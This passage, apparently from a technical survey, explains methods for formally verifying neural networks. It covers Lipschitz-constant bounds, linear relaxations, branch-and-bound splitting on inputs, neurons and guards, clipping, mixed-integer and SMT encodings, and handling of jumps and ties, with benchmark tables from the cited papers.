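The last two terms are the identity function written with two ReLUs. If h₂ can have either sign, the slope with respect to h₂ comes out as [−1, 2] instead of [0, 1]. This doesn't happen if the pooling comes after a ReLU layer, because h₂ is then never negative.

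*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* can detect such slack by adding a second problem in which every ReLU input must stay a certain distance away from 0, which excludes the kinks. Solving this problem gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If it equals the upper bound, both are exact. For x − 1 written with two ReLUs, the lower bound is 1 and the upper bound is 2.

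The lower bound alone isn't enough for a certificate, because the distance may be too large. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. The second problem gives 1 for any distance up to 1 but 0 for larger distances, and a verifier that relied on the 0 would report that the function is constant.

### Bounds and runtimes

Shi and colleagues first compared the methods on small 3-layer networks with 16 inputs, each of which could change by up to 0.1. The table shows their upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for different numbers of neurons per hidden layer. The first row is the global bound from the product of the layers' norms.

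| Method | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |
| LipMIP | 12.13 (exact) | 102.64 (stopped) | 456.89 (stopped) |
| *RecurJac* | 12.38 | 20.25 | 47.23 |
| Shi and colleagues | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 |

LipMIP solved the smallest problem in 16 seconds but reached the 1,000-second time limit on the other two, where its intermediate bounds were worse than the product of layer norms. *RecurJac* took about 17 seconds per network and the new method about 7.

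The new method doesn't always give a tighter bound than *RecurJac*. On a two-layer network with an exact constant of 15.42, *RecurJac* gave 15.45 and the new method gave 16.00. The optimality proof only compares lines for the same bounds on J and the ReLU inputs, so a difference in those bounds may explain this result.

The new method's bound is looser on larger regions. For the network with 64 neurons per layer, both methods found the exact constant, 15.49, when each input could change by up to 0.01. At 0.2, the new method gave 40.34, which is worse than the 33.02 from the product of layer norms. Since both bounds are sound, a verifier can use the smaller one.

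The tests on images used larger networks:

- The fully connected MNIST network has three layers, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer.
- The convolutional MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 8 filters each and a hidden layer of 100 neurons.
- The networks for CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, have two or four convolutional layers with 32 filters each and a hidden layer of 256 neurons.

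These are the average bounds over 100 test images:

| Network | Layer norms | *RecurJac* | Shi and colleagues | Time of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5.0 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8.2 s |
| CIFAR10, 2 convolutional layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11.2 s |
| CIFAR10, 4 convolutional layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 29.8 s |
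| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95.4 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137.0 s |

The original *RecurJac* code couldn't handle the CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues implemented RecurJac's interval rule in their own software to get results for those networks.

The new bounds are much tighter, but many are still too large for a practical robustness proof. For example, suppose the CIFAR10 network with two convolutional layers scores the correct class 10 points above any other. The gap between two scores can shrink twice as fast as a single score can change, so the bound guarantees the same classification only if each pixel changes by less than 10/(2 · 18,638), or about 0.00027. If pixels range from 0 to 1, this is about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Shi and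 colleagues also note that their method cannot yet handle networks with tens of convolutional layers, and that their bounds may become much looser for other norms, such as Euclidean distance.

### Proving monotonicity

Some proofs need only the sign of a derivative. Shi and colleagues trained a 4-layer network with 512 neurons per hidden layer to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. If the lower bound on the derivative is positive over that whole range, the predicted score for high income provably rises with the feature.

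The new method proved this for 98 of the 100 people for hours worked per week, 58 for education, 40 for age, 7 for capital losses and 5 for capital gains. *RecurJac* proved it for 95, 55, 32, 4 and 0 people, respectively. Neither method proved a decreasing relationship for anyone.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the low numbers for capital gains and losses that the network learned little monotonicity there. The bounds don't establish this, because they may be too loose to prove monotonicity in cases where it holds.

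### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

The α,β-CROWN verifier now includes this construction as an ordinary operation. Li and colleagues show how to write a Lyapunov condition with a Jacobian operator in the middle of a program. The software replaces the operator with gradient nodes and bounds the whole expression at once. It can therefore bound ∇V(x) · f(x) as a function of x, whereas separate intervals for the two factors would ignore that both depend on x.

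The example f(x) = −x and V(x) = x² on [1, 2] shows the benefit. Intervals prove the condition ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x) only up to κ = 1/2, although it holds up to κ = 2. The gradient g = 2x is at least 2 and f is at most −1, so (g − 2)(f + 1) ≤ 0. Multiplying this out gives one of the McCormick inequalities:

g · f ≤ −g + 2f + 2 = 2 − 4x.

On the same interval, x² is at most 3x − 2, the line through its endpoints. With κ = 3/2, the sum g · f + κV is therefore at most 2 − 4x + 1.5(3x − 2) = 0.5x − 1, which is at most 0 for x ≤ 2. One linear pass proves a decay rate three times as large as the one proved with intervals.

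*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar bounds to verify barrier functions given by neural networks. The method bounds each partial derivative between two linear functions of x. It starts with the last layer and multiplies in the Jacobian of one earlier layer at a time, using McCormick inequalities to bound each product.

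For smooth activation functions, it also bounds the slope between two linear functions of the input, whereas Shi and colleagues use an interval. As the input of tanh goes from 0 to 1, the slope falls from 1 to 0.42. Two linear bounds can capture the fact that the slope is large only for small inputs, which is lost in the interval [0.42, 1].

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six control problems and verified the barrier function on the whole state space in each. They compared it with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, on the four problems without a control input. On networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the new method took 1.7, 5.8 and 25.4 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the first two and timed out on the third. On a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the new method took 145 seconds and dReal timed out.

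Running time depends on more than network size. One of the problems with a control input also used two layers of 64 neurons, but it took 2,147 seconds because the method had to examine about 3 million regions.

### Activations and continuity

All these methods need a function without jumps, but their stated assumptions differ:

| Method | Activation functions | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | ReLU, with a simple extension to leaky ReLU | Those of ReLU networks |
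| *RecurJac* | ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | Continuous, differentiable almost everywhere, slope between 0 and a constant |
| LipMIP | ReLU | General position, for an exact result |
| Shi and colleagues | ReLU in the tests, others with a bounded slope | A Clarke Jacobian exists |
| α,β-CROWN with gradient nodes | Those whose derivative has a linear relaxation | V differentiable, h continuously differentiable |
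| Vertovec and colleagues | tanh in the tests, code for sigmoid, ReLU and leaky ReLU | Activation has one-sided derivatives, barrier function continuously differentiable |

The conditions *RecurJac* places on activation functions rule out the step function, but they are still slightly too weak. The Cantor function meets all of them, and using it as an activation would give a false Lipschitz bound of 0. Requiring the activation to be Lipschitz fixes this, and every activation function the paper names is Lipschitz.

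ReLU networks generally fail the differentiability conditions on V and h, but the theory of conservative fields can still justify the proof. If the gradient enclosure includes every slope in [0, 1] at each kink, and the inequality holds for all of them, then V decreases at the required rate at almost every moment along any path of the system. Since V is Lipschitz, it therefore decreases overall.

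Gradient nodes for ReLU contain a jump, because the slope of ReLU is the step function. The jump is harmless as long as the verifier only bounds the values of these nodes. For example, if z lies in [−1, 1], the step function lies between the lines z and z + 1. But differentiating the gradient nodes again to bound second derivatives would miss the jump and could give a false proof that the gradient is constant.

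## Splitting a problem until each case is smooth or tight

Dual intervals and linear relaxations both lose precision when a box contains inputs on both sides of a kink, because the verifier must allow for both slopes. Splitting the problem into cases can remove this looseness. In each case, a ReLU may have a single slope, or the box may be so small that a rough bound is tight enough.

### Branch-and-bound

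The usual name for this procedure is branch-and-bound. Here "branch" means splitting the problem and has nothing to do with conditional branches in a program. To prove F(x) > 0 on a box, the verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole box, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on F.
2. If the bound is positive, drop the case, since the property holds there.
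3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If one turns up, stop, because the property is false.
4. If none turns up, split the case and put the parts on the list.

The property is proved once the list of cases is empty. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". For soundness, the cases only have to cover the whole box, so they may overlap.

For example, suppose we want to prove x − x² > 0.18 on [0.4, 0.6]. Interval arithmetic on the whole interval gives a lower bound of 0.04, which is too low. The two halves give 0.15 and 0.14, which are still too low. The four quarters give 0.1975, 0.2, 0.1975 and 0.19, which completes the proof after seven bounds.

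The cases are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many at once. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at a time.

The same loop can compute a maximum, such as a Lipschitz constant. Each case then has an upper bound, and the largest of these is the bound for the whole region. Only splitting the case with the largest bound can lower the overall bound, so the verifier always splits that case.

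### Splits on inputs, neurons and guards

An input split divides the range of one input, for example [0, 1] into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Each part of the input region is still a box, so the verifier can bound the network over it as before.

A neuron split fixes the sign of a ReLU's input z, so the ReLU returns z in the case z ≥ 0 and 0 in the case z ≤ 0. A guard split does the same for a conditional branch (g(x) > c ? f₁ : f₂), keeping only f₁ in the case g(x) ≥ c and only f₂ in the case g(x) ≤ c. Both splits remove the nondifferentiable operation from the graph in each case.

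However, the inputs in such a case usually don't form a box. The case comes with a constraint, such as g(x) ≥ c, and the bounding step has to use it. Consider this function for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]:

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ > 0 ? x₁ + 2x₂ : x₂)

The arms agree where x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the smallest value of F is −1. But the first arm reaches −3 at (−1, −1), an input for which the program never runs that arm. A guard split that ignores the constraint therefore still gives a lower bound of −3.

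Plain linear bound propagation has this weakness because it bounds each neuron separately, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that brings the constraint into the bound. In the first case x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so subtracting β times this sum can only lower the result:

x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ x₁ + 2x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂

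With β = 0, the right side can be as low as −3. With β = 1, only x₂ is left, and the bound is −1, which is exact. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for a good value without risking a false proof. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for these multipliers, and the α for the slopes of the lower ReLU lines.

### Clipping

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints in two ways that require less computation. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that still contains every input from the original box that meets the constraint. Complete clipping keeps the box and computes the best multiplier for the constraint exactly.

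Suppose the constraint in the example is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since each input is at most 1, the other must be at least 0. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to [0, 1] for both inputs, which gives a lower bound of 0 on x₁ + 2x₂. Complete clipping subtracts β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from x₁ + 2x₂, and the best bound comes from β = 2. This leaves 2 − x₁, which is at least 1, the exact minimum of x₁ + 2x₂ under the constraint.

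Finding the best β for one constraint is fast because the bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints only where a coefficient becomes 0. The verifier only has to sort these breakpoints, which are β = 1 and β = 2 in the example, and find the peak. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a speed test, each round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver limited to ten iterations.

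For a neuron deep inside the network, z isn't a linear function of the inputs, but bound propagation gives a linear upper bound z ≤ a · x + b. Every input with z ≥ 0 therefore satisfies the weaker constraint a · x + b ≥ 0, though some inputs with z < 0 may satisfy it too.

A failed proof can also supply a constraint. If the verifier finds that F(x) ≥ 2x − 0.5 on [0, 1], it has proved F(x) > 0 for every x > 0.25, so it only needs to keep checking [0, 0.25].

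The table shows the effect on three benchmarks from an annual verification competition, all solved with input splits. They cover neural controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and networks inside computer systems (nn4sys).

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
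| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needs the fewest cases, but it is slower on two of the three benchmarks because it does more work per case. This extra work saves time on the hardest problems. In a stability proof for a drone that moves in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN without clipping reached the three-day time limit. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion cases.

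### Inputs on the cut

The derivative of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] has the enclosure [0, 2] without a split. Splitting at 0 narrows the enclosure to {1} in both cases, which lowers the Lipschitz bound from 2 to the exact value, 1.

This leaves out x = 0, where both ReLUs have a kink. A verifier that insisted on every possible slope at that point would get [0, 2] back, however small it made the boxes. For a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, it can ignore the cut:

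1. Let x be a point on the cut. If the cut has zero volume, nearby points off the cut are enough to determine the Clarke Jacobian at x.
2. These points lie inside the cases, so the enclosures for those cases contain their Jacobians.
3. The enclosures are closed sets, so they also contain the limits of these Jacobians. The hull of the enclosures therefore contains the Clarke Jacobian at x.

In the example, the hull of the two cases is {1}. For |x|, the cases give {−1} and {1}, and their hull is [−1, 1], which is the correct set at 0. The argument fails for the step function, where both cases give {0}.

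A cut can also have volume. The input of the outer ReLU in

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)) − 5 · ReLU(−x)

is exactly 0 for every x ≤ 0. If a verifier splits this neuron into the strict cases "greater than 0" and "less than 0", it loses all of these inputs. Only x > 0 is left, where f has slope 1, so the verifier reports a Lipschitz constant of 1 although the true value is 5.

Using ≥ and ≤ instead avoids the error, because each tie then belongs to both cases. The derivatives are still correct because both arms have the same value at every tie, and two Lipschitz functions that are equal on a set have the same gradient at almost every point there.

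### Splitting for Lipschitz constants

*LipBaB* computes exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks by splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. It bounds the Jacobian in each case by multiplying interval matrices, and it always splits an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All neurons in earlier layers already have fixed signs, so the split neuron's pre-activation z is exactly linear in the inputs, and constraining its sign restricts the inputs to a half-space. Linear programs check which sides of the split contain any inputs and whether the new constraint also settles other neurons.

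In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), one split at x = 0 determines whether each neuron is active, so the method needs three cases: the original and its two parts. In general, it needs at most 2p − 1 cases for a network with p linear regions. It uses strict inequalities, which are safe as long as every cut has zero volume. The linear solver's tolerance can cause it to accept an impossible case, but this can only make the result too large, which is still sound.

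For a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the first bound was 131.7. The method lowered it to 33.9 after 9 seconds and reached the exact constant, 19.4, after 56 seconds.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method to all continuous piecewise linear operations, including max-pooling and GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of neurons. Each linear piece must have a nonempty interior, so a single point cannot be a piece. In `(x == 0 ? 0 : x)`, therefore, only the arm `x` counts, which gives the correct slope of 1.

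Exact computation can give much tighter results than faster methods. For a GroupSort network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the exact Lipschitz constant was 4.49. LipSDP, a widely used method based on convex optimization, gave a bound of 8.83, and the product of layer norms gave 10.41. The exact computation took 358 seconds, compared with 0.016 seconds for LipSDP. On another network, LipSDP returned 5,895, which is below the exact constant of 10,802 and so is not a valid upper bound. Even a theoretically sound method can give a false bound if its numerical solver fails.

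The size of the region matters a great deal. For a GroupSort network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, Splittgerber measured these constants:

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| [−0.2, 0.2] | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| [−0.4, 0.4] | 4.12 | 136 s |
| [−1, 1] | 4.23 | 365 s |

For a ReLU network of the same size, the computation over all inputs hadn't finished after 12 hours.

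Shi and colleagues bound Lipschitz constants by combining neuron splits with their linear relaxation of J · Δ. On the fully connected MNIST network, up to 60 seconds of splitting lowered the average bound from 688 to 397. *LipBaB* reached 948 in about the same time, which is worse than their method without any splits, because its interval bounds are so loose that it needs far more cases. On the convolutional MNIST network, splitting barely lowered the bound, from 5,473 to 5,459.

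Their splits leave out a thin slice around the kink. One case ends at z = −10⁻⁹ and the other starts at z = 10⁻⁹, so the slope in each case is exactly 0 or 1. This would be dangerous if the verifier also used the split to shrink the input region. For example, ReLU(x + 10⁻¹⁰) − ReLU(x − 10⁻¹⁰) has slope 1 only between −10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, and splitting on its first ReLU would leave out that whole interval.

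The method as described avoids this danger because splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged, so the cases still cover every combination of slopes. But this also limits how much splitting can tighten the bound. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), splitting both neurons leaves a case in which both slopes are 1, so the bound stays at 2 even though no input produces this combination.

### Choosing what to split

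The simplest rule for input splits is to halve the longest edge of the box. A second rule, which Li and colleagues often prefer, also takes into account the bound's sensitivity to each input. If the linear lower bound on F is a · x + b and input i ranges over [lᵢ, uᵢ], the verifier halves the edge with the largest |aᵢ| · (uᵢ − lᵢ). For example, if the lower bound is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 5], the scores are 10 and 0.5, so the verifier halves the edge for x₁ even though the edge for x₂ is longer.

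The second rule isn't always better. If F is linear in x₁, the bound has no error in that direction, and after the cut one half has the same minimum as before.

Most rules for choosing which neuron to split estimate how much each split would improve the final bound, because a large network can have thousands of undecided neurons and trying every split would take too long. Shi and colleagues estimate this improvement by multiplying the area between the two lines that bound J · Δ by the neuron's coefficient in the final bound.

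The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at 0, which makes both parts linear. Splitting [−1, 3] at its midpoint, 1, would leave the kink inside the left part. For a sine, a tanh or a product, the best point is less obvious. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN and chooses these points in advance. For many possible intervals [l, u], GenBaB finds the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts, and it stores the result in a table. Building the table takes about 1 to 13 minutes per network, and the verifier can then reuse it for any number of proofs.

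GenBaB also has a new rule for choosing which neuron to split. The first bounding pass stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the inputs. To score a split, the rule recomputes only the bounding lines for the operations directly after the neuron, then uses the stored bounds to write the result in terms of the inputs. An older rule drops some of the terms in this calculation, which makes its estimates less accurate.

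The next table shows how many of 100 robustness problems on CIFAR10 networks each version solved within 300 seconds. Basic linear bound propagation could not solve any of these problems. GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU.

| Network | No splits | Older rule, midpoints | New rule, midpoints | New rule, stored points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
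| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Choosing which neuron to split usually matters more than choosing where to split it. Splitting can't always make up for a poor starting bound. On a sigmoid network for MNIST with 9 layers of 100 neurons, splitting proved nothing beyond what the starting bound had already proved.

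The largest gains came on vision transformers, image classifiers that contain products, divisions and exponentials as well as ReLUs. On one such model, splitting raised the number of solved problems from 3 to 72, out of 92 for which an attack had found no counterexample. Splitting only the ReLUs solved 70, so most of the gain came from handling their kinks. In a benchmark on power grids, GenBaB proved 22 of 23 properties, compared with 16 without splits, and the remaining property has a counterexample.

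### Splitting in feedback systems

A controller in a feedback loop acts many times, and each action affects the next. To verify such a system over 50 time steps, we can put 50 copies of the controller and the system's dynamics into one computation graph. Input splits then divide only the range of starting states, and their effect may fade long before the last step.

CLIPPER, the method of Akinwande and colleagues, can also split the state at a later step, for example into speeds above and below some value at step 15, and it can split any neuron in any copy of the controller. To choose, it computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each node and splits where the gradient is largest.

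After a split at step 15, the old bounds for later steps are too wide because they allow for all states at that step, so CLIPPER recomputes them for each part. It encloses the dynamics with functions defined on a grid. If a cut falls between two grid lines, CLIPPER extends both parts to the nearest lines. The parts then overlap, but the analysis remains sound.

CLIPPER produced results for 10 of 12 problems from a 2025 competition. It proved six of the eight properties that hold, and it computed the reachable states for the four problems whose properties are false. The next best tools were CORA with eight results and *immrax* with seven. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three of the problems that both solved, in one case taking 7 seconds to CLIPPER's 106. All of these results are for discrete-time versions of the systems, so they don't directly prove anything about continuous motion.

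A separate test compared splitting at any step with splitting only the starting states, allowing up to 96 cases for each method. On two problems, splitting at any step gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller but took 25% and 15% longer.

### The number of cases

As with nested branches in DeepJ, the number of cases can double with each undecided guard, but many of these cases may be impossible. For example, in a network with one input and a single layer of 20 ReLUs, each ReLU has at most one kink, so the kinks divide the input line into at most 21 intervals. A verifier that detects impossible cases early can skip them. However, the number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of inputs and layers, so an exact method can take hours even on a small network.

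Splitting the input doesn't create new cases for each guard, but it can't decide a guard on a box that crosses the guard's decision boundary. For example, if we start with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 2] and keep halving the interval that contains 0, the cuts fall at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never at 0. One interval therefore always has 0 inside it, and the function's derivative enclosure on that interval is always [0, 2].

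The boundary crosses more boxes when there are more inputs. If the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0 and we divide the square [−1, 1]² into an n-by-n grid of boxes, it crosses n of them. With d inputs, the number of crossed boxes grows like nᵈ⁻¹. Splitting these boxes further still improves bounds on the output, because a slope error has less effect on a smaller box. To tighten bounds on the derivative, we need to split on a neuron or guard, or make a cut that happens to follow the boundary.

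### When splitting is complete

Input splits always decide whether F(x) > 0 on a box, given enough time, if four conditions hold:

- F is continuous.
- The enclosure of F shrinks to a single value as the box shrinks to a point.
- The splitting rule eventually makes every edge as short as necessary.
- The minimum of F isn't exactly 0.

If the minimum of F is positive, the enclosure error eventually falls below it, and every case passes. If F is negative at some point, it is also negative on a small region around that point. Some box eventually fits inside that region, and testing its midpoint gives a counterexample.

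The fourth condition matters for a property like (x − 1/3)² > 0 on [0, 1], which is false only at x = 1/3. Repeated halving never produces this number, and binary floating-point arithmetic can't represent it, so the loop may run forever. The sensitivity rule can violate the third condition, because it never cuts an edge whose coefficient in the linear bound stays at 0.

Once neuron splits have fixed the sign of every ReLU in a ReLU network, F is linear on a region with flat sides. A linear program then finds the exact minimum, even if it is 0. The same is true for guard splits if the program has finitely many guards and all guards and arms are piecewise linear. In both cases, the linear program has to include every constraint and be solved in exact arithmetic. For a tanh or a product, no finite number of splits makes the function linear, so the verifier again needs a minimum other than 0.

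The continuity condition fails at a jump. Any box that crosses the jump has an enclosure at least as wide as the jump, however small the box is.

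## Branches that make the output jump, and loops

A jump rules out a finite Lipschitz constant, but a verifier can still bound the output values, because each arm is usually an ordinary function on its own side. Take

h(x) = (x > 0 ? x + 1 : x − 1) for x in [−1, 1].

At x = 0 the output is −1, and just to the right of 0 it is slightly more than 1, so the jump has height 2. Suppose a later step divides by h(x), so we need to prove that h(x) is never 0.

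### Joining the arms or keeping them apart

The first arm runs for positive x and gives [1, 2]. The second runs for the other inputs and gives [−2, −1]. Their join is [−2, 2], which contains 0, so the proof fails. If the verifier keeps the two intervals separate, neither contains 0 and the proof succeeds.

Joining the intervals sometimes works as well as keeping them separate. To prove h(x) > −3, only the smallest output matters, and it is −2 either way. The join loses precision when the property, or a later operation, depends on the values between the two intervals.

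Smaller boxes don't help if they still cross the jump. Even a cut at exactly 0 may not be enough, because the box [0, 1] still contains x = 0, where the guard fails and the output is −1. The join for that box is therefore [−1, 2]. A guard split avoids this by using only x + 1 in the case x ≥ 0 and only x − 1 in the case x ≤ 0. The first case includes the output 1 at x = 0, which the program never returns, but an extra output can't make a proof unsound.

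Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, built a verifier around such cases. They write a network as a composition of affine functions (a matrix product plus a constant) and case lists. A case list pairs conditions with functions and returns the result for the first condition that holds. The conditions can combine tests of the form xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ < 0. To write h this way, we first compute −x, then use two cases:

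1. If −x ≥ 0, return x − 1.
2. If x ≥ 0, return x + 1.

At x = 0 both conditions hold, and the first one determines the output, as in the original program. The two branches can give different values there, so the format allows jumps, although Gehr and colleagues used it for ReLU and max-pooling, which are continuous.

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how AI2 analyzes a case list. AI2 splits the current set of values along the conditions, applies the matching affine function to each part, and joins the results into one set. The join keeps the method fast but makes it incomplete.

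The kind of set also affects how tight the bounds are. A zonotope can represent the join for h as x = n₁ and h = n₁ + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ range over [−1, 1]. Then h − x = n₂ lies in [−1, 1], whereas intervals give [−2, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−3, 3]. But the zonotope still contains h = 0.

AI2 can also keep several zonotopes instead of one. The user can choose how many (*Optimization and Abstraction*, 2019). Two are enough for h, but ten undecided guards in a row can produce 1,024 combinations, so a verifier with a smaller limit has to join some of them.

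### A binary variable for the guard

Mixed-integer programming can keep all the cases in one problem. We add a variable a that is 1 if the guard holds and 0 if it doesn't, and we write y for the output. For h on [−1, 1], the constraints are:

- a − 1 ≤ x ≤ a
- −M(1 − a) ≤ y − (x + 1) ≤ M(1 − a)
- −Ma ≤ y − (x − 1) ≤ Ma

This encoding is called big-M after the constant M. If a = 1, the first line requires x ≥ 0 and the second requires y = x + 1. If a = 0, the first line requires x ≤ 0 and the third requires y = x − 1. In each case, M makes the constraint for the other arm too loose to have any effect.

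To prove that h is never 0, we add the constraint y = 0 and look for a solution. If a = 1, then y = 0 requires x = −1, but x must be at least 0. If a = 0, then y = 0 requires x = 1, but x must be at most 0. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds.

The constant M must be at least 2, the largest difference between the arms. With M = 1, the case a = 1 requires y = x + 1 and y − (x − 1) ≤ 1, which is impossible because the left side is 2. The case a = 0 fails in the same way. The problem then has no solutions, so the solver would report any property of h as proved, even a false one.

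A large M is sound but makes the problem harder to solve. Solvers usually begin by allowing a to be any number from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, M = 2 then allows y in [0.5, 1.5], while M = 10 allows [−3.5, 5.5]. The verifier therefore needs tight bounds on the arms before it sets M.

In binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, some of these bounds are easy to find because a sum of k such terms lies between −k and k. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) uses this fact. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (2022) gives a stronger encoding for staircase-shaped activations, which are common in networks with low-precision numbers. A stronger encoding lets a fast, inexact verifier prove more true properties.

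### Solving path by path

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical case analysis with a solver for arithmetic. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends the SMT-based verifier Marabou to the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. The extended Marabou can handle binarized networks that also contain ordinary layers, which earlier methods couldn't do because they translated the whole network into logic.

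The solver guesses values for all variables and repairs them one constraint at a time. In one example, the inputs are v₁ in [1, 2] and v₂ in [−1, 1], the sign function receives b = 0.5(v₁ − v₂ + 1), and the output is twice the sign. The solver checks whether the output can be 5 or less. It tries v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, which gives b = 1, but its first guess for the sign is −1. It changes the sign to 1, then changes the output from −2 to 2, and all constraints hold.

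If repairs fail, the solver splits on the sign and tries both cases. Bounds can make a split unnecessary. In this example, b is at least 0.5, so the sign is always 1.

Symbolic execution applies the same idea to a whole program. A path is one sequence of guard outcomes, and the verifier analyzes each possible path separately. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, give an example in which a neural network computes y from an input x in [−5, 5]. The program then sets z to x + 10 if y ≤ 1 and to x − 5 otherwise, and the property is z ≤ 1. If the network's output lies in [−2, 2], there are two paths:

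- On the path with y in [−2, 1], z lies in [5, 15], which violates the property.
- On the path with y in (1, 2], z lies in [−10, 0], which satisfies it.

A robustness proof for a program with branches has to cover the branch conditions. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) studies a classifier that combines thresholds with neural networks, but its proofs cover only two of the networks. A small change to the input could still cross a threshold and change the classifier's output.

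### Strict guards and ties

The guard of h, x > 0, is a strict inequality. Linear and mixed-integer programs allow only ≤, ≥ and =, so at x = 0 the big-M constraints allow both a = 0 and a = 1, and therefore both −1 and 1 as outputs, although h returns only −1.

This is sound but can prevent a proof. On [−1, 0], h is always negative, but the solver finds the false counterexample x = 0, y = 1. The verifier can detect the error by running the program at x = 0, but it still has no proof. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) encodes a = sign(b) as a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0, which has the same effect because a can be −1 or 1 when b = 0.

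Amir and colleagues instead leave a small gap, splitting the sign function into b ≥ 0 and b ≤ −ε for a small positive ε. This excludes the false value at 0, but the solver can miss a failure at an input with b between −ε and 0. They therefore state that their method is sound and complete if ε is small enough.

Sometimes a strict inequality can be replaced by a non-strict one with a gap without changing its meaning. If b is a sum of terms that are all −1 or 1, it is a whole number, so b < 0 is equivalent to b ≤ −1. For a double-precision number x, x > 0 is equivalent to x ≥ 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, but most solvers can't distinguish a gap this small from 0. Allowing both arms at a tie is therefore generally safer.

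### Linear relaxations of steps

Linear bound propagation also works across a jump. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the step function (z > 0 ? 1 : 0) lies between two lines:

z/u ≤ step(z) ≤ 1 − z/l.

The constants 0 and 1 are also valid bounds, and they can be better when one end of the interval is close to 0. For example, the upper line has slope 1,000 when l = −0.001. The sign function is twice the step function minus 1, so doubling these bounds and subtracting 1 gives bounds for the sign function.

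The two lines are always 1 apart at z = 0, however small the interval is. For ReLU on [−δ, δ], the gap at 0 is δ/2, so it shrinks with the interval.

Rounding to the nearest whole number satisfies

z − 1/2 ≤ round(z) ≤ z + 1/2.

If a network rounds to multiples of s instead, the error is at most s/2, so the output lies between z − s/2 and z + s/2. These bounds are a good relaxation if z ranges over many jumps, but a poor one if it crosses only one. If z crosses no jump, as when s = 1 and z stays in [−0.4, 0.4], the output is constant and needs no relaxation.

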